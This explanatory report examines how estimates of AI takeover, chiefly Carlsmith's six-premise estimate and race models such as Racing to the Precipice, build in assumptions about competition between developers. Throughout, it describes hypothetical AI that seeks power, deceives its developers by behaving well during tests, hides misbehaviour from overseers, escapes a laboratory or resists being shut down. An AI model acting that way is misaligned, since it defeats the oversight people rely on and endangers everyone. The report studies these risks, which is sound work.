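# How far estimates of AI takeover already assume competition between developers

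## What is a takeover estimate, and what makes a risk structural?

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its wishes. Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have published estimates of how likely it is. Many of them reach their figure by splitting the outcome into steps, and some of those steps concern whether companies and governments will build very capable systems, release them, and keep using them despite signs of trouble. The final percentage may therefore depend as much on a guess about how people act when a rival is close behind as on the technology itself, which readers who see only that percentage may not realize.

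Reading such a figure takes some simple arithmetic and one idea from political science, that of a structural risk.

### From misalignment to a percentage

The estimates in this report concern takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues objectives its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its objectives down line by line, and the system can learn to earn the reward in ways they did not foresee. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define misalignment a little more narrowly, as cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. One of their examples is a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, which human overseers accept.

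Misalignment alone does not produce a takeover. The system must also be capable enough and be deployed, meaning that it has real influence in the world, through either public release or use inside the company that made it. A developer that notices the misalignment may keep the system in the laboratory. Some AI catastrophes would also involve no misalignment. If a dictator used obedient AI to seize power, for example, that would be misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that misaligned AI with general abilities poses catastrophic risks, but also that aligned AI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans.

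Forecasters usually estimate the probability of takeover by premise decomposition. They break the outcome into steps, give each step a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known estimate has six premises, but three are enough for an invented example.

1. Developers build a system powerful enough to take control, and it is misaligned: 40%.
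2. People deploy that system: 50%.
3. The system takes lasting control and nobody manages to stop it: 25%.

The product is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%. In symbols, with M for the misaligned system, D for its deployment and T for the takeover:

P(M and D and T) = P(M) × P(D | M) × P(T | M and D)

The upright bar means "given that", and most mistakes with this method come from forgetting it. The deployment line covers only misaligned systems, some of which would show warning signs in testing and not be deployed. So if developers deploy 90% of all the powerful systems they build, 90% is the wrong figure for that line, and using it would raise the answer from 5% to 9%. The takeover line covers only misaligned systems that have been deployed. If testing stops the clumsy ones, those that get through will tend to be good at hiding their aims, and their chance of takeover may well be higher than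 for misaligned systems in general.

When an estimate is a product of probabilities, halving any one of them halves the estimate. Lowering the chance of misalignment from 40% to 20% reduces the estimate to 2.5%, and so does lowering the chance of deployment from 50% to 25% instead. A better training method could bring about the first change and a binding agreement between companies the second, but a reader couldn't tell from the result which had happened. The factors also don't divide neatly into technical and human ones. The first premise looks technical, but it includes the decision to build the system and decisions about how much time to spend making it safe.

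### Accident, misuse and structure

A premise about deployment is a premise about what people will do, and people often do risky things because their situation puts them under pressure. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gave researchers a vocabulary for this and argued against the habit of sorting AI risks into just misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly with malice, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. Accidents involve harm from AI behavior that nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road.

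They complained that analysts who use this division tend to look only at the last step in the causal chain, which is the person who misused the tool or the system that failed. The remedies, such as ethics guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment for the guilty, then tend to target the same step. The causal chain is often much longer. They illustrated this with one account of the First World War, in which Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation and so helped to spread the war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. If the account is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

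Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that AI can change the incentives people face, and that existing incentives also shape how people build and use AI. As an example of the first, nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easy to track missiles and submarines, a state might fear losing that ability and escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI systems. For the second, they quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought his country would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed. Takeover estimates mostly concern this second kind of influence, but the two can reinforce each other. One question Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask of any technology is whether it makes competition look more winner-take-all, and a technology that does will also increase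 the pressure on its developers.

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone define structural causes as incentives that make even competent and well-intentioned actors more likely to do something harmful. They compare this to an avalanche, where one can ask which skier set it off or how the slope became so steep. Many people might trigger the slide, so preventing it by focusing on individuals would mean stopping every one of them.

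Zwetsloot and Dafoe pair the avalanche example with a test, which is to ask what would have happened if one actor had shown more patience, skill or goodwill. If the danger would have dropped sharply, it makes sense to focus on that actor. They argue that in many situations the level of risk "would basically be left unchanged", and in those cases one has to examine the structure.

### The Uber crash

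Their main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit on 18 March 2018 while pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision software. Two months later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such crashes, released preliminary findings. Fortune (2018) reported that the car's sensors had observed Herzberg about six seconds before impact, but that its automatic braking was disabled. According to Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, Uber told investigators that it kept emergency braking off when the car was under computer control to reduce erratic driving.

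According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers made that choice because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit over its poor market prospects. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that more and better engineers might have helped, but they say career pressure inside the company and market pressure outside it also raised the risk.

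Business Insider's 2018 reporting, based on internal emails and interviews with seven current and former employees, gives strong evidence that the unit was under pressure. Its leaders feared cancellation, were planning a demonstration ride for the chief executive, and ran a bonus scheme that rewarded some staff for hitting milestones fast. A planning document asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration. Two days after it went out, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They said they were doing this for safety, because sudden manoeuvres could surprise other drivers and a human operator sat ready to take over. One employee remarked that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. That the pressure led to the braking decision is therefore a plausible inference, not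 an established fact. Competition contributed indirectly, since the leaders feared for the unit's future largely because it lagged behind its rivals.

The full investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), appeared nine months after the essay and showed that the commentators who had blamed the car's perception were partly right. The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarded the record of her movements each time, and registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

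"The emergency brake" also refers to two systems. Uber's own software delayed hard braking for one second because the company worried about false alarms, then braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision altogether. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted a separate braking system, which Uber switched off during automated driving because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations.

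The NTSB named the human operator's inattention as the probable cause; she had been streaming a television show on her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors, but not competition between companies. It also found that about five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, which Uber said let it increase the number of test vehicles. This finding fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument better than the brakes do. After the crash, Uber put the second operator back and worked with Volvo to run both braking systems together. Safer arrangements were apparently possible before the crash, though they would have taken more time and staff.

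Whether the crash counts as structural under the one-actor test depends on who the "one actor" is. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, so one person behaving better could have saved Herzberg. But the test is about the level of risk, and with a different operator the next crash would be nearly as likely. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018, with only infrequent checks, and the NTSB cites a body of research showing that people are very poor at watching for the failures of an automated system. More cautious managers should reduce the risk from the unit's cars a good deal. The crash therefore looks structural from the position of an engineer or an operator, but much less so from that of the company.

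### One careful developer among several

The risk of takeover puts a careful company in a harder position than the risk of car crashes does. If Uber is careful, pedestrians are safe from its cars whatever its rivals do, but however careful one AI developer is, everyone remains exposed to a misaligned system from another.

In another invented example, five developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a takeover. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18.5%. Making one developer perfectly safe lowers this only to 15.1%, while halving the risk from all five lowers it to 9.6%. One developer has even less influence if all five share a flaw in their training methods and so fail together or not at all. In that case, one company's withdrawal doesn't change the risk. But if a single developer is far ahead and only its system could take control, the whole risk depends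 on that company's conduct. Whether takeover passes the one-actor test therefore depends partly on how many organisations will be able to cause one.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, which Dafoe co-wrote, restates the test for AI systems. Shah and colleagues count a harm as structural when it arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or systems and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. A takeover by a single misaligned system can have both misalignment and structure as causes. Aligning that system would have prevented its takeover, which suggests misalignment was the cause, but if a competitor's equally misaligned system would have taken over a month later, aligning the first would only have delayed a takeover by a month, which suggests a structural cause as well. Shah and colleagues expect such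 mixtures and say that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. Clarke and Whittlestone go further and treat structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, so they doubt that it makes sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural.

In the invented 5% estimate, the chance of deployment was 50%, which could itself be an average. Perhaps the forecaster thinks that, once a powerful misaligned system exists, there is a 60% chance that its developer is in a close race. If the developer would deploy the system with probability 70% in a race and 20% otherwise, the average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. With the same system and the same flaws, the whole estimate would have been 7% if the forecaster had been certain of a race and 2% if they had assumed none. (A race might also leave less time for safety work and so make misalignment more likely, which would widen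 the gap.) A forecaster who writes down only "50%" has made an assumption about competition without showing it. If a takeover needs both a misaligned system and people who deploy it, does the final number measure how hard it is to build a system that does what its makers intend, or how hard that is for people under a particular amount of pressure?

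## Where does competition enter Carlsmith's six premises?

None of the six premises in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) mentions competition, but he mentions it several times when explaining the probabilities he gives them. He explains every step of his estimate at length, which makes its assumptions about competition easier to find. Writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funded AI safety research, he put the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. He raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

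### Systems that seek power

Carlsmith restricts the argument to what he calls APS systems, named for three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve their objectives. They also have strategic awareness, meaning their models cover what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. An APS system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent people from turning it off.

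Carlsmith worries that a system like this would seek power its designers never meant it to have. Power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with a faulty objective would usually have a reason to acquire some. To show that many faults are less serious, he imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends all the electricity to one of two towns. That AI is misaligned and could do harm. It would be far more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to serve that town better, or resisted the engineers who tried to take the grid back. He calls this second kind of behaviour misaligned power-seeking and shortens "power-seeking" to PS.

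A system is practically PS-misaligned if it would seek power in unintended ways in some situation it will actually meet once deployed. Full PS-alignment is a much higher standard, since it requires that the system not seek power in this way in any physically possible situation. Carlsmith thinks full PS-alignment will be very difficult to achieve. He is much less sure about practical PS-alignment, which depends on a system's circumstances as well as its objectives and abilities.

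This definition already allows for the effects of competition. A company that keeps a flawed system on narrow tasks under close supervision may never expose it to the situation that triggers the flaw. If the same company is in a hurry and connects the system to thousands of customers' bank accounts, that situation may arise within a week. The same software would be practically PS-aligned in the cautious case and practically PS-misaligned in the hurried one.

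### Six premises and their product

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises. The short names in this table are for convenience.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility: by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Difficulty: practically PS-aligned systems are much harder to develop than practically PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
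| 4. Damage: some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the six probabilities is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1%. This report counts disempowerment, the fifth premise, as AI takeover, so the probability of takeover is the product of the first five, or 5.4%. The sixth premise, catastrophe, is a judgement about how good or bad the future would be after a takeover, so competition between developers does not affect it.

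Carlsmith invites readers to use their own forecast of when APS systems will become feasible. A reader who is certain this will happen by 2070 and accepts his other numbers gets 7.9% instead of 5.1%. A reader who is also certain of the strong incentives gets 9.9%.

Carlsmith warns against relying on any of these figures. Using low and high values for every premise gave him results from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He would also add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, a system might escape from a laboratory before anyone chose to deploy it, or someone might build one purely out of scientific curiosity.

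The May 2022 note gives only a new overall probability, so readers can't tell whether Carlsmith had come to expect powerful AI sooner, to think alignment harder, or to trust developers less.

### A chapter on deployment but no premise

The report has a full chapter on deployment, but none of its six premises is that someone will deploy a misaligned system. The difficulty premise concerns systems that look attractive to deploy, and the damage premise starts with systems already in use. The 65% for damage therefore has to cover the combined chance that someone deploys such a system, that it meets a situation that triggers its power-seeking, and that the harm exceeds $1 trillion.

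Carlsmith first states the incentives premise as incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but in the chapter where he assigns probabilities, he mentions only incentives to build them. His explanations in that chapter are the best guide to which premises include his judgements about deployment.

Competition plays a small part in Carlsmith's incentives premise. He gives the premise 80%, mainly because people will want AI systems that can plan and have some grasp of how the world works. Running a company or a research programme seems to call for both abilities. Current training methods may also make planners the cheapest kind of system to develop, or produce planning as a by-product. He counts this as an incentive too, just as people who want tables have incentives to make flammable ones if they can't afford any other kind. The remaining 20% comes mostly from the chance that collections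 of specialised systems will do the work just as well. Elsewhere in his report he expects competition to push companies to increasingly automate the pursuit of their long-term goals, but a company with no rivals would want useful systems too.

Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty premise depends on developers' behavior as well as engineering, and competition is one of several reasons behind it. The estimate reflects his doubts about whether developers can control what a system aims at, and whether a misaligned system would look good enough for anyone to want to deploy it. He expects ordinary testing to expose many faults, and fear of regulation, lawsuits, public anger and personal harm to make doubtful systems less attractive. But a system might deceive its developers, or they might overestimate their ability to predict or control it. Some might also take the risk knowingly because of "dysfunctional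 competitive dynamics", externalities and uneven levels of caution.

An appendix to the report gives a hint of how much incentives affect this number. In it, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The 35% is for the difficulty premise without the assumption of strong incentives. He explains that it is lower than 40% because, without such incentives, a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive to deploy.

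His two figures imply a third. If strong incentives have an 80% chance and the difficulty premise has a 40% chance when they exist, then its chance x when they don't exist must satisfy

0.35 = 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × x

which gives x = 15%. His probability for the difficulty premise is therefore more than twice as high with strong incentives as without them. The exact value means little, because replacing 35% with 34% or 36% moves x to 10% or 20%, and "incentives" here includes the plain usefulness of planning systems. Still, the answer to an apparently technical question depends considerably on what people stand to gain.

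Competition is most explicit in Carlsmith's reasons for the damage premise. He expects many organisations with very different levels of caution to be able to build APS systems, and he is pessimistic about international coordination and about making developers bear the full consequences of the risks they create. He expects the less responsible ones to use these systems despite the risk of failure, which would pressure the rest to follow or fall behind. He gives a 35% chance of avoiding such damage because people may heed earlier warnings, the systems may be too limited to do this much harm, and everyone has a strong interest in preventing a trillion-dollar failure.

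Carlsmith gives brief reasons for the disempowerment premise. He writes that the world might "get its act together" after damage on that scale, though this is far from certain. In his chapter on correction, he explains why competition could still matter at this stage. Safety measures may cost money or reduce a system's performance. Without strong coordination, this puts cautious organisations at a disadvantage, including people trying to use well-behaved AI systems to stop the others.

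### What goes into the decision

Carlsmith uses a simple model to explain why anyone would deploy a practically PS-misaligned system. It treats the decision-makers at a company or government as a single agent. They form a belief about whether the system is aligned, based on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tests are, whether the system is deceiving them, and how familiar they are with such problems. They then weigh the advantages and disadvantages of deployment, both if the system is aligned and if it isn't, and compare deployment with alternatives such as further testing, retraining or scrapping the project.

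He presents this as a flow chart, but it also fits in one line. Let p be their probability that the system is misaligned. Let A be the benefit to them if it is aligned, M the benefit if it is misaligned (it may earn money for years before it misbehaves), C the cost to them if it is misaligned, and W the value of their best alternative. They deploy if

(1 − p) × A + p × (M − C) > W

With invented values of p = 10%, A = 100, M = 60 and C = 500, the left side is 90 − 44 = 46. If the developer has no rival, another year of testing followed by a safer launch might be worth 80, so it waits. If a rival would capture most of the market during that year, waiting might be worth only 20, so the developer deploys, even though the system and the developer's opinion of it are the same as in the first case.

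In this example, the rival changes W, the value of waiting. An externality, meaning harm that falls on people other than the decision-maker, affects C. Suppose the harm to everyone would be 5,000, of which the developer bears only 500. Counting all of it changes the left side from 46 to −404, so deployment is bad for society whatever any rival does. But a developer with no rivals would still deploy the system if its only alternative were to scrap it and get nothing, because 46 is more than zero.

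Carlsmith lists seven motives for deployment without sorting them. Sorting them shows how few amount to competition in the strict sense.

| Motive | Kind | If there were no rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with a competitor | Rivalry | Disappears |
| Preventing someone else from deploying first | Rivalry | Disappears |
| Profit | Private gain, with an externality | Remains |
| Power for oneself, one's company or one's country | Private gain, with an externality | Remains in part |
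| Prestige | Private gain, with an externality | Remains |
| The thrill of scientific progress | Private gain, with an externality | Remains |
| Curing diseases or developing greener technology | Good intentions | Remains |

Some of these overlap. Power is partly relative, so a country that wants more of it usually has a rival in mind. A developer may also want to be first out of both rivalry and good intentions, because it believes that its own system, though below its usual standards, is safer than the one a competitor is about to release. But a truce between competitors would leave most of the list in place. Liability or regulation could weaken the profit motive by making developers pay for more of the harm. Someone who wants to cure cancer and believes the system is safe needs better evidence about whether it is.

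Carlsmith treats takeover as an externality, like pollution, but accepts that the people who deploy the system would lose power or die along with everyone else, whereas an emitter's own share of climate damage is usually small and comes late. He argues that each deployment may add only a little to the risk while many deployments by many organisations add a great deal, and that no single system need cause the catastrophe. He also argues that fear of death does not always prevent recklessness, since people have risked their lives for glory, ideology, military victory and scientific discovery.

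Rivalry makes this worse because time spent on safety is time not spent on making a system more capable. A developer that would have been careful with a secure lead may accept more risk without one. Its competitors may then do the same, which puts more pressure on the first developer. Carlsmith also says that even if careful developers did not take more risk, those who spent less on safety could advance faster, so the least careful organisations might end up with the most powerful systems. But he notes that responsible developers may also tend to have more money and talent.

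### Deploying in ignorance and deploying knowingly

The difficulty premise includes the words "even if relevant decision-makers don't know this", so it covers both developers who believe their system is safe and those who know or strongly suspect it isn't. How much of the risk comes from competition depends a good deal on which kind of developer is involved.

A developer can misjudge a system without any deception. The system may behave well in every test, then encounter something the tests never covered or acquire new abilities after deployment. Carlsmith thinks this is a serious possibility because people understand modern AI systems poorly and the systems operate in a changing world.

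The system may also deceive its developers. If it has long-term objectives and understands that deployment would give it more influence, it has a reason to behave well until then. Carlsmith cites a rudimentary version from an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. His program measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, so some of them avoided deletion. These organisms had no plans or objectives, so the experiment is weak evidence about what an APS system would do, but it shows that selection for passing a test can produce organisms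 that pass without having the trait the test was meant to ensure.

Deception weakens the case for blaming competition. In the invented example, suppose the system has convinced everyone that the chance of misalignment is 0.1%, and the developer has no rival and counts the full harm of 5,000 to society. The left side of the inequality is then 99.9 − 4.9 = 95, which is more than the 80 from further testing, so the developer would deploy the system even without competition. Carlsmith is unsure how common successful deception will be. It requires a system that cares about the longer term, has enough to gain from deployment, and escapes detection by people who will probably be looking for deception.

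Competition can also contribute to ignorance. A developer in a hurry has less time to test and may prefer not to look hard for a fault that would delay the launch. So competition could be partly responsible even for a takeover that began with an honest mistake.

People's motives matter much more directly when they deploy a system knowing that it may seek power. They might expect to profit before any trouble starts, believe they can contain it, or think the dangerous situation will rarely arise. They might also fear what happens if a rival deploys first. Carlsmith includes such cases in his estimate. He counts power-seeking as "unintended" even when the designer thought it likely and deployed the system anyway, though he admits that this line isn't very principled. The report doesn't give separate probabilities for ignorant and knowing deployment, so readers can't tell how much of the 5% would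 remain if developers never released a system they suspected would seek power.

To explain why people might take such a risk, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans. The scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, clean energy prototypes and military strategies, but they don't care about helping people and would seize power in some circumstances if it got them more food and entertainment. Then a pandemic breaks out, and everyone knows that the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine. Some people want their help to win an election, make a billion dollars or gain a military advantage, and those who refuse it start losing to those who accept it. As people find more uses for the chimpanzees, the chimpanzees get more opportunities to take control.

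The example illustrates how hard it could be to leave a dangerous but useful intelligence in the laboratory. It also mixes all three kinds of motive. A world government with no rivals would still want the vaccine, and a monopolist would still want the billion dollars. Only the elections and the military contest require a competitor. The example also assumes misalignment, since the chimpanzees are disposed from the start to seize power under some conditions. Much of the report is about the separate question of whether AI developers will be stuck with systems like that. Carlsmith quotes a similar comparison in announcing a shorter version of the report for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. In the quoted passage, people are learning to build something like "a second advanced species" without knowing whether they can control it.

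### Would warnings be enough?

Before any system could take over, weaker ones would probably misbehave in ways that people noticed. They might lie to their developers or try to access computers without permission. Carlsmith calls such incidents warning shots and thinks they should worry everyone a great deal. If they were sure to produce an adequate response, both knowing deployment and much unknowing deployment would become unlikely, but he gives several reasons to doubt that the response would be adequate.

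Some of these have nothing to do with competition. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and a hasty fix may hide it. Penalising a system for lying, for example, might teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. More capable systems may also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so warning signs could stop appearing while the danger remained.

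His other reason is that some developers may not heed the warnings. He finds it plausible that at some point nearly all cautious developers will know that existing systems would seek power in realistic circumstances, but that others will use those systems anyway, either because they think the risk is smaller or because they are willing to take it for profit, power or an advantage over a rival. This would put pressure on the cautious developers.

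Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years after that, emissions were still a growing problem, partly because so many actors contribute to them and each bears only a little of the harm. Carlsmith concedes that AI failures could be more sudden and direct than climate damage and easier to trace to whoever caused them. These differences should make a response easier, so the comparison is stronger evidence that clear warnings can fail than that they will fail with AI.

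Carlsmith also mentions several more encouraging cases from history. Accidents at nuclear plants led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps by more than was wise. Fewer states have nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. Scientists have largely refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. A frightening enough AI failure could lead to product recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some kinds of system. He thinks such measures, together with progress in alignment research, could well prevent a catastrophe. Much depends on how fast AI improves, because rapid progress would leave little time to learn from one failure before a worse one.

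### Unsafe products sell badly

Market demand is another reason to doubt that developers will release dangerous systems. Carlsmith points out that if engineers couldn't build planes that stayed in the air, very few people would fly, so there wouldn't be constant crashes. Similarly, if developers couldn't give household robots the right objectives, he would expect them to struggle to sell the robots, and wouldn't expect to see lots of robots killing people's cats. A system that ignores instructions or constantly games its tests isn't worth much to anyone, and even a reckless company would probably notice these problems before launch.

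Failures after launch can be expensive too. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 cost the company about $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions more in cancelled orders. This supports his point that companies have strong financial reasons to care about safety. It also shows that those reasons aren't always enough, since they didn't stop Boeing from selling the aircraft.

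This commercial pressure mainly removes systems with visible faults. Carlsmith is most worried about a system that is extremely useful, behaves well in testing, and seeks power only in circumstances the tests didn't reproduce. Customers would reward its maker. The more such a system can do, the harder it is to withhold, particularly if a competitor has something similar.

Carlsmith's best evidence that competition needn't lead to recklessness comes from medicine. Drug companies compete hard and have a lot to gain by reaching the market first, but they don't appear to be in a race to the bottom on safety. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have raised the minimum level of safety high enough. The example supports the claim that competition can be safe when strong institutions surround it. Competition between AI companies therefore isn't enough to infer disaster,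 but a forecaster still has to guess whether such institutions will exist in time. Drugs are also easier to test in one respect, because an APS system might behave better during testing in order to win approval.

### If rivals coordinated

Rivals could coordinate by agreeing to stop trying to outpace each other, which would weaken their motives to keep up and to get there first. Or they could accept binding rules with inspections and penalties, which would weaken the profit motive too. Carlsmith doesn't recalculate his estimate for either case, but readers can infer from his reasons which premises would change.

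The probability of the feasibility premise would not change if the agreement covered only testing and release, but it would fall if the agreement slowed research so much that APS systems might not be possible by 2070. The probability of the incentives premise would fall a little at most, because planning systems would still be useful.

Less competition should lower the probability of the difficulty premise for two reasons. Developers with more lead time could do more safety research and limit the situations in which they use a system, and misaligned systems would look less attractive to people who didn't fear losing a race. The drop would be smallest if alignment is so hard, or deception so effective, that extra time makes little difference. In a footnote, Carlsmith disagrees with researchers who want to focus on interactions between many groups of people and many AI systems. He says he would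 feel substantially better about the future if developers could reliably align a single system with its designers' intentions. This fits the role of safety costs in his argument, since competitors would have little to gain from cutting corners on alignment if aligned systems were as cheap and capable as misaligned ones.

Carlsmith appeals to poor coordination most explicitly when he explains the damage premise, and better coordination should reduce the risk most clearly there. If developers coordinated, fewer would release systems they distrusted, and a warning that reached one of them could change what all of them did. However, any agreement between them would have to include the least cautious organisations capable of building an APS system, because he worries mainly about those.

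Coordination could raise or lower the probability of the disempowerment premise. It should lower it because governments and companies that already worked together would be better placed to shut down a dangerous system and accept the losses from doing so. But the premise applies only after serious damage has occurred. If coordination had prevented most deployments of systems known to be dangerous, a larger share of the remaining failures would involve systems that had fooled everyone, and those might be harder to stop. The 40% estimate could then rise even as the overall risk of takeover fell.

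## How does competition lead developers to deploy unsafe systems?

Carlsmith assumes that a developer with a close rival will accept risks it would otherwise refuse. Economists and philosophers have used simple game-theory models to work out when this is true and how much difference it makes. The probabilities in these models are illustrations, not forecasts, but the models make each developer's goals and knowledge explicit, so a reader can see which assumption produces the danger.

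### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later work on AI races often cites, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the outcome then depends only on that team's safety level. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

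A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, reflects how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

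Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The extra risk of disaster matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

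s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If five teams with μ = 2 and e = 1 all start at total safety, a team that gives up one percentage point of safety raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, which is worth 0.005. It also becomes one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Its chance of winning is about 1/5, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 1/5 = 0.002. The gain is larger, so every team reduces its safety. They stop at s = 0.4, where winning is worth only 0.4 and the gain has fallen to 0.002. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 60%. With two teams, each has a 1/2 chance of winning, so the expected loss is 0.005. This equals the gain, so both teams stay at total safety and there is no risk of disaster.

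A team with four rivals will probably lose, and its precautions matter only if it wins. It therefore risks less by dropping them than a team with one rival does, even though it is no greedier or worse informed.

### Hostility, knowledge and the number of teams

With μ still at 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
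|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity never makes the race more dangerous, because a team that can live with a rival's success has less reason to gamble.

More surprisingly, a team that learns it is weak drops precautions to compensate, and sometimes wins because the others are weaker still. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose e = 1, so losing is worth nothing to the runner-up, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it with a level just below 0.2, and would prefer a roughly 20% chance of success to losing. The leader therefore lowers its level to 0.3, where the runner-up couldn't overtake it even with no precautions.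 A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can choose total safety without being overtaken.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors make the race riskier. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger proportion into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI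 has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). But when there are few firms, giving each one more resources can make the race safer, because they spend some of the extra on safety.

### Many chances for one reckless deployment

In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If several developers can each deploy a dangerous system, the risk grows with their number. For example, if each developer independently has a 10% chance of deploying recklessly, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten.

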